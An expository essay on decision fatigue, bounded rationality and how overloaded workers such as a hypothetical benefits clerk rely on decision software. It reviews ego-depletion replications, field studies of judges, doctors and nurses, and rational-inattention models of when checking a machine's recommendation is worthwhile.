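# Decision fatigue and the handing of responsibility to machines

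## What it means to hand a decision, and the responsibility for it, to a machine

Decision fatigue is a supposed shift towards decisions that take less effort after a person has made many decisions. Many people who make decisions all day can now leave part of the work to software. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) lists personnel work, welfare, credit, policing and criminal sentencing among the fields where organisations use such software. One question is whether overload and tiredness lead people to hand decisions to machines. Another is whether people who do so then feel, or are, less responsible for the result. Evidence on one question does not answer the other, since people might rely on a machine all day and still feel responsible for a refusal, or feel little responsibility for refusals they decided on alone.

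A clerk in a benefits office might have 80 files to decide each day, which gives her six minutes a file if she works eight hours without breaks. For each file, a computer system recommends whether to grant or refuse the claim.

### Limited minds, overload and fatigue

Economists traditionally modelled choice with an ideal agent who knows all his options, foresees their consequences and can calculate which is best (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). The economist Herbert Simon thought this model needed drastic revision. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he saw no evidence that people in complicated situations make, or could make, the calculations it requires. He wanted a theory of choice for agents with limited information and computing capacity. This idea is called bounded rationality, a phrase that first appeared in Simon's work in 1957, according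 to Competition Policy International.

In Simon's alternative, called satisficing, a person sorts possible outcomes into good enough and not good enough, then takes the first option they find that leads to a good enough outcome. Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and he must accept or reject each before he sees the next. To set the best possible minimum price for each day, he would need to know the odds of every offer on every later day. He doesn't know them, so he starts with a high minimum, adjusts it as offers come in, and accepts the first offer that meets it. His standard, which Simon called the aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

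Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. In two positions he tried, searching for a good move instead of the best one reduced the number of sequences he had to examine to fewer than 100.

The clerk, too, satisfices at nine in the morning as well as at four in the afternoon, so a simplified decision doesn't by itself show that she is tired. If people take the first satisfactory option, the order in which they meet the options matters a good deal, and a recommendation at the top of the file puts one ruling first. But a clerk who accepts the recommendation without asking whether it is good enough is doing less than satisficing, since even Simon's seller looks at the price.

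Information overload is a narrower condition, in which a person receives more information than they can process in the time available. Anyone given six minutes to read a thirty-page file would experience it, however rested they are. It ends when there is less to read or no time limit. Decision fatigue, if it exists, depends on what the person has done beforehand, so the clerk would treat file 75 differently from file 5 even if the two were identical and she had six minutes for each.

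Researchers disagree about whether decision fatigue exists. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* presents it as a known phenomenon in which cognitive performance falls during successive decisions under high workload. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, treat it as a hypothesis, which is safer. They grant that the idea is plausible, because hard cases take mental effort, long effort is unpleasant, and people who find effort unpleasant turn to simpler strategies. But they object that researchers have rarely said in advance how fatigue should change a decision. A tired clerk might decide faster because she reads less, or slower because each page takes her longer, and an investigator who sees either pattern afterwards can call it fatigue. Andersson and colleagues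 set their predictions in advance, tested them on nurses at a Swedish telephone advice line, and found evidence that there was no difference.

### Using, consulting, approving, delegating

Engineers have long used graded scales to describe how people and machines divide work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain that the scale's intermediate levels differ in what the machine does (suggest, recommend or decide) and what the human still does (decide, approve or veto). The researchers add that such scales are contentious, partly because they omit how the person and machine interact.

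Four levels, rather than ten, are enough to describe the clerk's work with the software. She uses it as a tool when she has it add up a claimant's payslips and then makes the ruling herself. She takes advice when she reads its recommendation alongside the file and forms her own view. She approves a proposal when the software produces a ruling that takes effect once she confirms it. She delegates when the software issues rulings without her.

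*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes comparable roles for the users of AI agents, which are software that takes actions in an environment such as a computer desktop. The operator directs the work, the approver steps in when the agent gets stuck or needs approval for a consequential action, and the observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Two other roles, the collaborator and the consultant, fall between operator and approver and share or steer the planning. They matter less here because a yes-or-no ruling on a claim leaves little to plan.

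Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the software's capability. The same program could act as the clerk's calculator or decide claims without her. In most workplaces, she will not make that choice. Adensamer and colleagues point out that the employees who must work with these systems usually have no say in whether the organisation adopts them.

The official label can also mislead. The office may call the recommendation advice, but if the clerk presses "confirm" after a glance, she is approving a proposal. If she would press it whatever the file contained, she has in effect delegated the decision. Feng and colleagues worry about this kind of rubber-stamping in the role they call approver. They also note that when an agent needs only a simple approval to produce a result, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

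Reliance means acting on a machine's output, right or wrong, and overreliance means acting on it when it is wrong. If all 80 recommendations are correct and the clerk confirms them all, she has relied heavily on the machine without overrelying on it, although she may have been unable to tell a correct recommendation from a wrong one.

### Four senses of responsibility

Causal responsibility is how much a person's own contribution determined the outcome, and it is distinct from duty. Lagnado and Gerstenberg give the example of a woman who does not vote in a poll that ends in a tie. How far her absence caused the tie is a separate question from what she owed as a potential voter. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) makes the same distinction for people who work with automated systems, between the duties of an operator's job and the influence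 the operator's actions really have.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, put a number on that influence. Let X be the clerk's rulings and Y the machine's recommendations. Her share of causal responsibility is

H(X|Y) / H(X),

where H(X) is the entropy of her rulings, a measure of how uncertain an onlooker would be about them, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the onlooker knows the recommendations. Suppose the machine recommends 40 grants and 40 refusals. If the clerk follows it every time, nothing remains uncertain and her share is zero. If she departs from it on four files in each group, her share is already about 47 per cent, because the onlooker can no longer be sure of any single ruling.

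The measure captures influence but not diligence. A clerk who reads every file closely and agrees with the machine 80 times scores zero, the same as a clerk who opens none of them.

Felt responsibility is how responsible a person feels for an outcome, which may differ from her actual share. Douer and Meyer had 60 students play factory inspectors, who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective while a red or green signal showed a classification system's verdict. Students who were poor at the task but had an accurate system would have done best with a 12 per cent share of the decision. They kept 46 per cent because they overestimated how well they could judge the rectangles, and they did worse than if they had always followed the signal. More human responsibility is therefore not always better for the people whom a decision affects. The students' ratings of their own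 contribution rose and fell with their real share, but in the statistical analysis, the strongest intermediate influence on those ratings was how good they thought the system was, ahead of what they had actually contributed. The ratings provide little evidence about guilt because the questions concerned reliance and contribution.

Attributed responsibility is how much blame or credit other people assign to a person. Whether she deserves it is a question of moral responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes from merely having caused something. A claimant who loses his benefit may blame the clerk, the office or the software, perhaps without knowing who determined what.

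Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the clerk, the forum might be a supervisor or an appeals tribunal. Adensamer and colleagues adopt a distinction from the management literature between responsibility for performing a task, which people can usually delegate, and accountability that comes from law or from the organisation, which they usually cannot.

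Under these definitions, the four acts affect the clerk differently. The entries for felt and attributed responsibility are possibilities, and only evidence about real people can confirm them.

| Act | Causal | Felt | Attributed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | Almost all hers; a wrong sum now has another source | Little reason to change | Little reason to change | Hers |
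| Taking advice | Falls as she gives the recommendation more weight | May fall, especially if she thinks the machine better than herself | Observers may fault her for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice | Hers |
| Approving a proposal | Zero if she confirms everything | May fall sharply, or persist because she pressed the button | May stay with her because her name is on the ruling | Still hers |
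| Delegating outright | None for the single ruling; whoever chose to delegate is responsible for that choice | May vanish, or survive as unease about the choice | May move towards the manager or the maker of the software | Depends on whom the rules name |

The senses of responsibility differ most when a person approves a machine's decisions. The clerk may have no influence on a ruling and feel nothing about it, yet still have to defend it before a tribunal. She may also feel terrible about a wrongful refusal that she had no realistic chance of changing in six minutes.

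### The chain from overload to lost responsibility

The claim that overloaded people give up responsibility to machines combines three causal claims: that having too much to decide makes effort more taxing for a person, that this leads her to accept the machine's answer, and that accepting it makes her feel less responsible for what happens.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. The clerk may decide 80 files and rule on the last much as she ruled on the first, as the Swedish nurses appear to have done. Or deciding may become harder, and she may save effort without the machine, for instance by refusing every claim with a missing document or leaving the hard files for tomorrow. Some workers avoid the software. Adensamer and colleagues cite research on courts and web newsrooms in which managers praised the new systems while employees used them as little as they could. The clerk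 may also accept every recommendation and feel just as responsible as before, since her signature is on the letter.

The wish for less responsibility may also come first and lead to reliance on the machine. A rested clerk with only five files might hand over the one that would cut off a family's income because she does not want to be the person who did it. A survey finding that heavy users of the machine feel less responsible would fit either order. An experiment could separate the two by varying the number of files while holding the threat of blame constant, and then doing the reverse.

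Introducing a decision system may itself cause the overload it is meant to relieve. Adensamer and colleagues observe that organisations expect faster decisions once they have such systems, and still hold staff responsible for those decisions. A clerk who had 40 files a day, for example, may have been given more after the office bought the software.

There are four competing explanations for why people hand decisions to machines. The first, the theory of ego depletion, is that making decisions uses up a limited resource that self-control depends on, and people who have run low take the easiest answer available. The second is that people sensibly save effort by not checking a machine's answer when they expect the check to take more time and effort than it is worth. The third attributes the behaviour to the answer itself, which, with modern AI, is so fluent and complete that it replaces the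 thinking the person would otherwise have done. The fourth is that people let the machine decide to avoid responsibility and blame for the result.

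## The view that repeated decisions wear people down

The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced the term ego depletion in 1998. Lee, Chatzisarantis and Hagger (2016), in *Adequacy of the Sequential-Task Paradigm in Evoking Ego-Depletion*, describe the limited resource in Baumeister's theory of self-control as general and unitary, so resisting a biscuit and keeping one's temper draw on the same supply.

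Baumeister's group thought that making choices draws on the same limited resource as self-control. In their 1998 experiments, people who had resisted chocolates gave up sooner on a difficult puzzle. So did people who had freely agreed to give a speech that contradicted their beliefs, but the effect was much weaker among people who had no choice about giving it. The researchers concluded that choosing had used up some of the resource. If they were right, the benefits clerk would have little of it left after 74 rulings to help her resist the easiest answer on the next file.

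Many later experiments used a design described in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021). Some participants do a task that takes self-control, such as answering "blue" when they see the word "red" in blue ink. The others do an easy version in which word and ink match. Everyone then does a second task that takes self-control, and if the first group does worse, the researchers count the difference as ego depletion. In 2010 Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues pooled 198 such comparisons and found an average difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. At that size, about 73 per cent of those who did the easy task would score above the average of those who did the hard one.

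### Judges, doctors and nurses

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied more than 1,000 parole decisions that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months, according to Columbia Business School's *how extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). Two food breaks split each day into three sessions. They found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent to nearly zero within each session, then returned to about 65 per cent after the break. On the decision-fatigue reading, tired judges prefer to leave things as they are, which in these cases means refusing parole.

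Repeated decisions may wear shoppers down. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* cites research on German buyers customising an Audi, who became more likely to accept the default options after a run of complicated choices.

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, examined 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian doctors. They first considered whether prescribing each kind of drug takes less effort than not prescribing it. Patients often want antibiotics, and a doctor who prescribes them doesn't have to explain the alternatives. Statins, which lower cholesterol, take more work because the doctor has to think of them during a visit about something else, perhaps look up old test results, and persuade a patient who will feel no immediate benefit. Maier and colleagues therefore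 predicted that antibiotic prescriptions would rise over the day while prescriptions for statins and osteoporosis drugs would fall.

All three predictions held. After 15 more consultations, the odds that a doctor would prescribe an antibiotic were 8.7 per cent higher, while the odds were 21.9 per cent lower for statins and 25 per cent lower for osteoporosis drugs. Before statistical adjustment, doctors prescribed statins in 4.7 per cent of their first consultations of the day and in 1.9 per cent of their fortieth. The researchers also expected prescriptions of opioids and benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, to rise. Opioid prescriptions did not change significantly, and benzodiazepine prescriptions fell, although the fall did not recur in a second set of data from 2000 to 2003.

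*Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) covers about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline. With each call since a nurse's last break, the odds that the nurse would send the caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5 per cent. Sending the caller on is the safest decision for the caller, but it uses more of the health service's resources. The odds rose by 49 per cent on average from just after one break to just before the next. The time since the start of the shift made no significant difference, which is odd if decisions drain a mental resource all day, unless a short break is enough to restore it.

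Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) reviewed the healthcare research in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*. From 14,740 records they kept 82 studies, 72 of them quantitative. Decision fatigue had a significant effect in 45 per cent of the quantitative tests. That is far more than the 5 per cent or so expected by chance, at the usual threshold, if fatigue had no effect and researchers reported every test fairly. But this count doesn't show how large the effects were, and researchers who find nothing may never publish. The reviewers also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly, so the positive results may not all be evidence of the same thing.

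### Other reasons why decisions change during the day

People doubted the parole result as soon as it appeared. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell, said he wanted to see something similar in another group of judges. He suspected that the judges had put their cases in a particular order without the researchers realising. Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

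In *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) pointed out that the conclusion about meal breaks holds only if the order of cases is random, or at least unconnected with the timing of the breaks. If prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session and usually lost, favourable rulings would become rarer before each break and recover after it, even if the judges were not tired. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard examined 227 further decisions and interviewed lawyers and a parole panel judge, among others. The original researchers ran new analyses in reply and stood by their claim that legally irrelevant factors affected the rulings.

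Andreas Glöckner, who simulated the hearings in a 2016 paper, concluded that the original researchers had overestimated the size of the effect. Sensible planning could produce part of such a drop. If granting parole takes longer than refusing it, and a judge with ten minutes left before lunch puts off any case that looks long, the last cases heard will mostly be quick refusals. Levav later worked on a follow-up study that found a similar but weaker pattern. Andersson and colleagues cite other research on judges both for and against decision fatigue.

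The prescribing figures have a similar weakness, because patients' complaints may also vary by time of day. In their main analysis of Australian doctors, Maier and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age and sex, the weekday and the season, among other things, but not for the patient's complaint. If people with long-term conditions book morning appointments and people with sudden infections fill the late ones, antibiotic prescriptions will rise and statin prescriptions will fall over the day even if no doctor gets tired.

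### Repeating the laboratory experiments

The laboratory evidence for ego depletion has also weakened. Part of the problem was publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. As *Cognitive Reserve?* recounts, Carter and McCullough obtained the data behind the 2010 analysis and found substantial evidence of this bias. When they corrected for it with one statistical method, the effect disappeared, and the estimate fell below zero. Michael Inzlicht and colleagues praised their work but thought such corrections were too imprecise to establish the size of the effect.

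A new experiment avoids this problem if the researchers register their plan beforehand and publish whatever they find. Hagger and Chatzisarantis, who had worked on the 2010 analysis, organised one in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants and published the result in 2016. Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019), in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*, described the effect as "not distinguishable from zero". Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs objected that the coordinators had rejected his original procedure and that he had accepted the replacement reluctantly. Vohs then led a second project, published in 2021, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, a tenth of the 2010 estimate. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* also reports a failure to find the effect, in data from the Many Labs 3 project.

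Englert and Bertrams argue that the 2021 project provides no evidence either way. A negative result counts against the theory only if the first task required more self-control from one group than from the other, and nobody can measure the supposed resource directly. But if the only sign that a task was depleting is that people do worse afterwards, no negative result could count against the theory.

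Other researchers think that effort changes people's motivation rather than using up a resource. Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed that people who have exerted themselves are still able to continue but less willing to. Inzlicht and colleagues found some support for this in a 2020 experiment with 686 people. After hard mental work, participants settled for less evidence before they responded, but they were no worse at holding back a wrong response. So decision fatigue might exist even if ego depletion does not. The clerk might skim her last ten files because she no longer wants to read, but read them properly if she had a strong enough reason to.

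### A test with the predictions fixed in advance

Andersson and colleagues tested for decision fatigue among Swedish nurses. Two of them, Persson and Tinghög, had earlier reported an effect among orthopaedic surgeons, who scheduled an operation for about 40 per cent of the first patients in a half-day shift but only about 20 per cent of the last. The nurse study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers see the data. The researchers used 203,100 earlier judgements to work out which comparisons would be fair. They got access to 231,076 new calls, which 174 nurses had handled in the autumns of 2021 and 2022, only after the journal accepted their plan in May 2024.

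The nurses rate how soon each caller needs to see someone, on a five-step scale from "wait" to "immediately". A nurse takes about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours. Calls go to whichever nurse is available, in nearly random order, so nurses can't save the simple cases for the end of the day.

In the early afternoon, nurses finishing the morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just started. The first group had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the second had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same pool of callers in the same half-hours, so the time of day could not explain a difference in their decisions. For a second comparison, the researchers looked at busy stretches with at least five calls before and five after a break of 8 to 40 minutes.

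They derived two predictions from rational inattention, an economic theory of how people ration mental effort. The first was that tired nurses would more often choose their personal default, the rating a nurse most often gives for a given type of call, such as chest pain. A nurse who asks fewer questions has to depend more on what she already expects. The second was that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings. If a serious illness seems unlikely but would take more questions to rule out, a high rating saves the nurse those questions and is also safe for the caller.

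Neither prediction held. Most of the 231,076 calls fell outside the two comparisons, so the results depend on far fewer calls. The bracketed ranges in the table are 95 per cent credible intervals, which each have a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Difference when tired | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
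| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | Personal default | 6,158 | Odds 7% higher (6% lower to 20% higher) | About 67 |
| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | Urgency | 9,648 | 0.050 standard deviations higher (−0.002 to 0.102) | About 22 |
| Before a break against after it | Personal default | 2,779 | Odds 9% lower (23% lower to 6% higher) | About 26 |
| Before a break against after it | Urgency | 3,794 | 0.041 standard deviations lower (−0.103 to 0.020) | About 48 |

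A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 22 for no effect means the results were 22 times more likely if fatigue made no difference than if it shifted decisions in the predicted direction. It is not the probability that decision fatigue is false, which also depends on how plausible the idea seemed beforehand. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at about 96 per cent, but someone who had thought an effect ten times as likely as none should now favour no effect by only about two to one.

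The factor also depends on which effects the rival hypothesis allows. Andersson and colleagues modelled the possible effects as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, although the urgency scale runs only from 0 to 4. A hypothesis that allows such large shifts predicts a tiny observed shift badly, even if that shift is real. This matters most for urgency in the shift comparison, where the tired nurses' ratings were slightly higher and the credible interval barely includes zero.

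The intervals are therefore a better guide than the Bayes factors. The researchers had planned the study to detect effects half as large as the one among the surgeons, meaning a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or a 50 per cent rise in the odds. All four intervals lie below those values, so an effect of that size is unlikely, though a very small one remains possible.

In the Swedish data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3 per cent at around six in the evening and 21.1 per cent at around midnight. Another team might have published this rise as decision fatigue, but Andersson and colleagues put little weight on it because different people call at different hours. Someone with a mild complaint can see a local doctor during the day, for instance, so calls after the clinics close may be more serious. When they compared tired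 and fresh nurses at the same hour, hardly any difference remained.

They accept that fatigue may have a weaker effect, or an effect only in certain settings. They studied one organisation and never asked the nurses how tired they felt. They also had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, so twenty minutes of paperwork could be counted as a rest. That might help explain why they found no effect of breaks when the Scottish researchers did, though the two teams also measured different decisions. But neither study found that nurses decided very differently after hours of work.

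### Long days, busy days and more options

Newer field studies have not settled the matter. In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) analysed about two million consultations with 317 doctors in the Israeli military. The doctors granted sick leave in 12.4 per cent of consultations between 8 and 9 a.m. and in 8 per cent between 4 and 5 p.m. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3 to 3 per cent by noon, dropped after lunch and returned to 3 per cent by 4 p.m. Antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections showed no consistent trend, unlike those in Australia.

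Gutman and colleagues attribute the changes to decision fatigue. They suggest that granting sick leave is demanding for a military doctor, who must weigh the soldier's health against the needs of the unit. But a tired doctor might just as plausibly grant leave to end the conversation, so a rise in sick leave could also have been attributed to fatigue. The researchers measured tiredness by the hour of the day, and sick leave might have declined simply because the sickest soldiers came first thing in the morning.

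Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, looked for fatigue that builds up over days. They followed 43 doctors at two American hospitals, who typically worked seven days in a row. For each working day, they checked for possible signs of poor decisions, such as prescriptions for two drugs that counteract each other or a patient whose blood sugar fell too low. The number of days a doctor had worked in a row made no detectable difference, but each additional patient raised the odds of at least one of these signs that day by 10.7 per cent.

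A doctor with more patients has more chances for something to go wrong, so this does not necessarily show that busier doctors decide worse. At least one event occurred on about 23 per cent of the days, and the median load was 13 patients. If every patient carried the same fixed risk, a fourteenth would raise the odds of at least one event by roughly 9 per cent, even if the doctor decided just as well.

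Having too many options could also overwhelm someone who is fully rested. In a 1995 experiment, Redelmeier and Shafir asked doctors whether they would keep to an existing treatment plan or choose an alternative. When there was one alternative, 47 per cent of the doctors took it, but when there were two, only 28 per cent took either. The researchers thought the harder choice had led doctors to keep the existing plan, and their result encouraged the view that software should show doctors few options.

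Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, tested this again in a randomised trial and found the opposite. They gave 402 American doctors two fictional cases. In one, the doctor planned to refer a patient with hip pain to a surgeon. In the other, a patient with back pain had asked for more of an opioid, and a computer alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead when the doctor began the order. Doctors chose an alternative in 44 per cent of their decisions when they saw only one, and in 62.1 per cent when they saw two or more.

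Doctors who picked at random would also have chosen an alternative more often when more were offered. But the share choosing one would then have kept rising with a third and a fourth alternative, and it did not. In the back-pain case it was 55.2 per cent with two alternatives, 58.8 per cent with three and 55.2 per cent with four. Altinger and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have grouped the similar drugs together and taken their number as an implicit recommendation. The trial is good evidence against the idea that any extra option sends doctors back to the existing plan. It is weaker evidence about overload, because each doctor made only two decisions and saw at most four alternatives, all of them similar drugs.

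### What fatigue could explain about machines

None of these researchers tested whether tired people rely more on a machine. The Swedish nurses used a decision-support system that guided them through callers' symptoms, but Andersson and colleagues had no data on how the nurses used it. Perhaps the tired nurses relied on the system more, and that kept their ratings steady. The back-pain case in Altinger's trial comes closer to a test, because doctors who chose an alternative were following a computer's suggestion. But every doctor in that case saw an alert, and the researchers did not compare tired doctors with rested ones.

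Even a large and certain effect of fatigue would therefore support only the first step in the argument that overload leads to lost responsibility. If the judges and the Scottish nurses were tired, they saved effort without any machine, by refusing parole or referring callers elsewhere. Fatigue might even make people rely on a machine less. If the clerk fell back on her usual ruling when she was tired, as Andersson and colleagues expected the nurses to do, she would overrule the software whenever it recommended a different one.

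## The view that accepting the machine's answer saves effort sensibly

According to the second explanation, people accept a machine's answers because they avoid effort unless they expect it to be worthwhile. Even a fully rested clerk may have good reason to confirm a recommendation without reading the claimant's file, since reading takes time, the machine is usually right, and other claimants are waiting.

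### What effort costs

In 2013, Kurzban and colleagues proposed an alternative to the theory of ego depletion. According to *When do we experience effort?*, which is critical of their theory, they take the feeling of effort to be a person's sense of the cost of continuing a task. Much of this is opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the person could do with the same mental abilities. While the clerk reads one file, she can't start the next, answer a colleague or plan her holiday. The more she values those alternatives, the harder the reading feels.

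On this account, overload can give people more reason to save effort even before they are tired. A clerk who arrives at nine to find 200 files on her desk may hurry through the first.

Evidence that people ration their effort doesn't rule out that they also wear out, so both accounts may be partly right. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* describes three limits on effortful work that researchers have proposed: the energy it takes, the attraction of easier and more pleasant tasks, and the small number of demanding processes the mind can run at once. It adds a fourth limit, the weakening of the parts of the mind that do effortful work as a task goes on. If so, reading gets harder during the day, and a clerk who reads less is responding sensibly to a real loss of ability.

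Effort isn't always unwelcome either. Dreisbach and Jurczyk (2021), in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, cite evidence that people avoid mental effort much as they avoid physical effort, but point out that people also climb mountains when they could take the cable car and play chess when they could watch television. A clerk who enjoys a puzzling file has less reason to skip it.

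### When checking is worth the trouble

A simple rule can illustrate how these costs and benefits combine. The rule and its numbers are an illustration, not a finding about real clerks. Checking a recommendation is worthwhile when

q × d × s × L > c

Here q is the machine's error rate, and d is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one. L is the loss if a wrong ruling goes out, s is the share of that loss the clerk bears, and c is the time and effort the check takes. The left-hand side is the loss she can expect to avoid by checking.

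Suppose the machine is wrong on 5 per cent of files and a check catches 80 per cent of its errors. A wrong ruling creates an hour of extra work, all of it for the clerk. The expected saving from a check is 0.05 × 0.8 × 1 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. If a check takes her 2 minutes, she should check. The other rows of the table each change one number.

| Situation | q | d | s | L (minutes) | c (minutes) | Expected gain (minutes) | Sensible choice |
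|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 | 60 | 2 | 2.4 | Check |
| The clerk is tired | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 | 60 | 3 | 2.4 | Accept |
| The machine is better | 0.02 | 0.8 | 1 | 60 | 2 | 0.96 | Accept |
| Others share the blame | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 60 | 2 | 1.2 | Accept |

The clerk accepts in the last three cases, each time for a different reason. A manager who saw only that staff were confirming more recommendations couldn't tell whether they were tired, the software had improved or the office had begun to spread the blame. Confirmations could also rise for other reasons. A backlog would raise c, and if a check found only half the errors, the gain would fall to 1.5 minutes.

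Skipping a check may be sensible for the clerk but bad for other people. When others share the blame, a check takes 2 minutes and still saves 2.4 minutes of work in total, but the clerk skips it because half of that saving goes to someone else. She may also want to share the blame for its own sake, which is a separate motive. She doesn't count the claimant's lost income unless she cares about it or has to answer for it.

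Claimants receive twice as many wrong rulings with the better machine, because the clerk stops checking its answers. Over 80 files, the original machine makes four errors on average. The clerk checks every file and catches 3.2 of the errors, so 0.8 wrong rulings go out. The better machine makes only 1.6 errors, but she checks nothing, so all 1.6 go out. The clerk is still better off, because she saves 160 minutes of checking and spends only 48 more minutes correcting mistakes.

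### Deciding how much to find out

The rule treats checking as all or nothing, but a real clerk might read only the page about income. In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in papers of 1998 and 2003, people choose how much to learn and what to learn about. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applied the theory to choices between separate options, such as confirming or overriding a recommendation.

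In Matějka and McKay's model, a person starts with some beliefs about what each option is worth. She decides what information to gather, then picks the option that looks best. The effort of gathering information depends on how far it reduces her uncertainty, measured by entropy. Matějka and McKay compare this to asking yes-or-no questions that each take effort. The clerk stops asking when the next question would take more effort than the answer is worth to her, so she is rarely certain and sometimes wrong.

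The probability that she chooses option i is

P(i) = w(i) exp(v(i)/λ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> w(j) exp(v(j)/λ)

Here v(i) is the true value of option i in this case, which she doesn't know exactly, and λ (lambda) is the cost of a unit of information. The exponential function, exp, grows faster and faster as its input rises, so a valuable option gets a large number, especially when λ is small. The prior weight, w(i), is the probability that she would choose option i before learning anything about this case. The denominator adds up the same expression for every option j, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

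Suppose the clerk's prior weight is 0.9 for accepting and 0.1 for overriding, and for one file overriding is worth 2 units more than accepting. If information costs 1 unit, exp(2/1) is about 7.4. Overriding then scores 0.1 × 7.4 = 0.74 and accepting scores 0.9, so the probability that she overrides is 0.74/1.64, or about 45 per cent. The probability rises to about 86 per cent if information costs 0.5 and falls to about 23 per cent if it costs 2. A clerk who finds reading harder is therefore more likely to miss the same error.

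Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the information cost. If overriding were worth 4 units more instead of 2, a clerk with an information cost of 1 would also override 86 per cent of the time. This is because Matějka and McKay chose to let a person take in more information when more is at stake, whereas Sims's 2003 version of the model gives her a fixed capacity.

These calculations keep the prior weights fixed. In the full model, the clerk adjusts them, because they depend on the information cost and must match how often she chooses each option. The adjustment can be large. Suppose overriding is right for one file in ten, and a mistake in either direction loses her 2 units. In the model's solution, a clerk with an information cost of 0.5 overrides about 84 per cent of the files that need it. With a cost of 1 or 2, she does best to learn nothing and confirm everything. Rubber-stamping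 can therefore be the best policy for someone who weighs costs and benefits perfectly, even if she knows that a tenth of the recommendations are wrong.

The more effort it takes to absorb information, the more people rely on what they already believed, which is why Andersson and colleagues expected tired nurses to fall back on their usual ratings. But the theory doesn't specify what those beliefs are. If a clerk trusts the software more than her own habits, she will override it less when she is tired. Unless researchers measure the beliefs first, the theory could fit either an increase or a decrease in overriding.

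Matějka and McKay also prove that giving a person a new option can make her more likely to choose one she already had. A clerk might confirm every recommendation because overriding rarely gains her much. If her office then lets her refer files to a fraud team, which saves a great deal if the claim is fraudulent but causes a great deal of trouble if it isn't, she has a reason to read the file. She may then notice an ordinary mistake and override a recommendation she would previously have confirmed.

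The theory can also allow for people who have trouble telling the options apart. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, finds that such people are drawn towards the features most common among the options around them. The exact formula depends on measuring information with entropy, and Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that other measures lead to other formulas. The percentages above therefore show which way the clerk's choices would move, but not how far a real clerk's choices would move.

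### Experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh effort against benefit in this way. Earlier experiments had found that people accepted an AI's wrong answers just as often when it explained them, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had been too much work to check, since people gain little from an explanation if checking it takes as long as doing the task.

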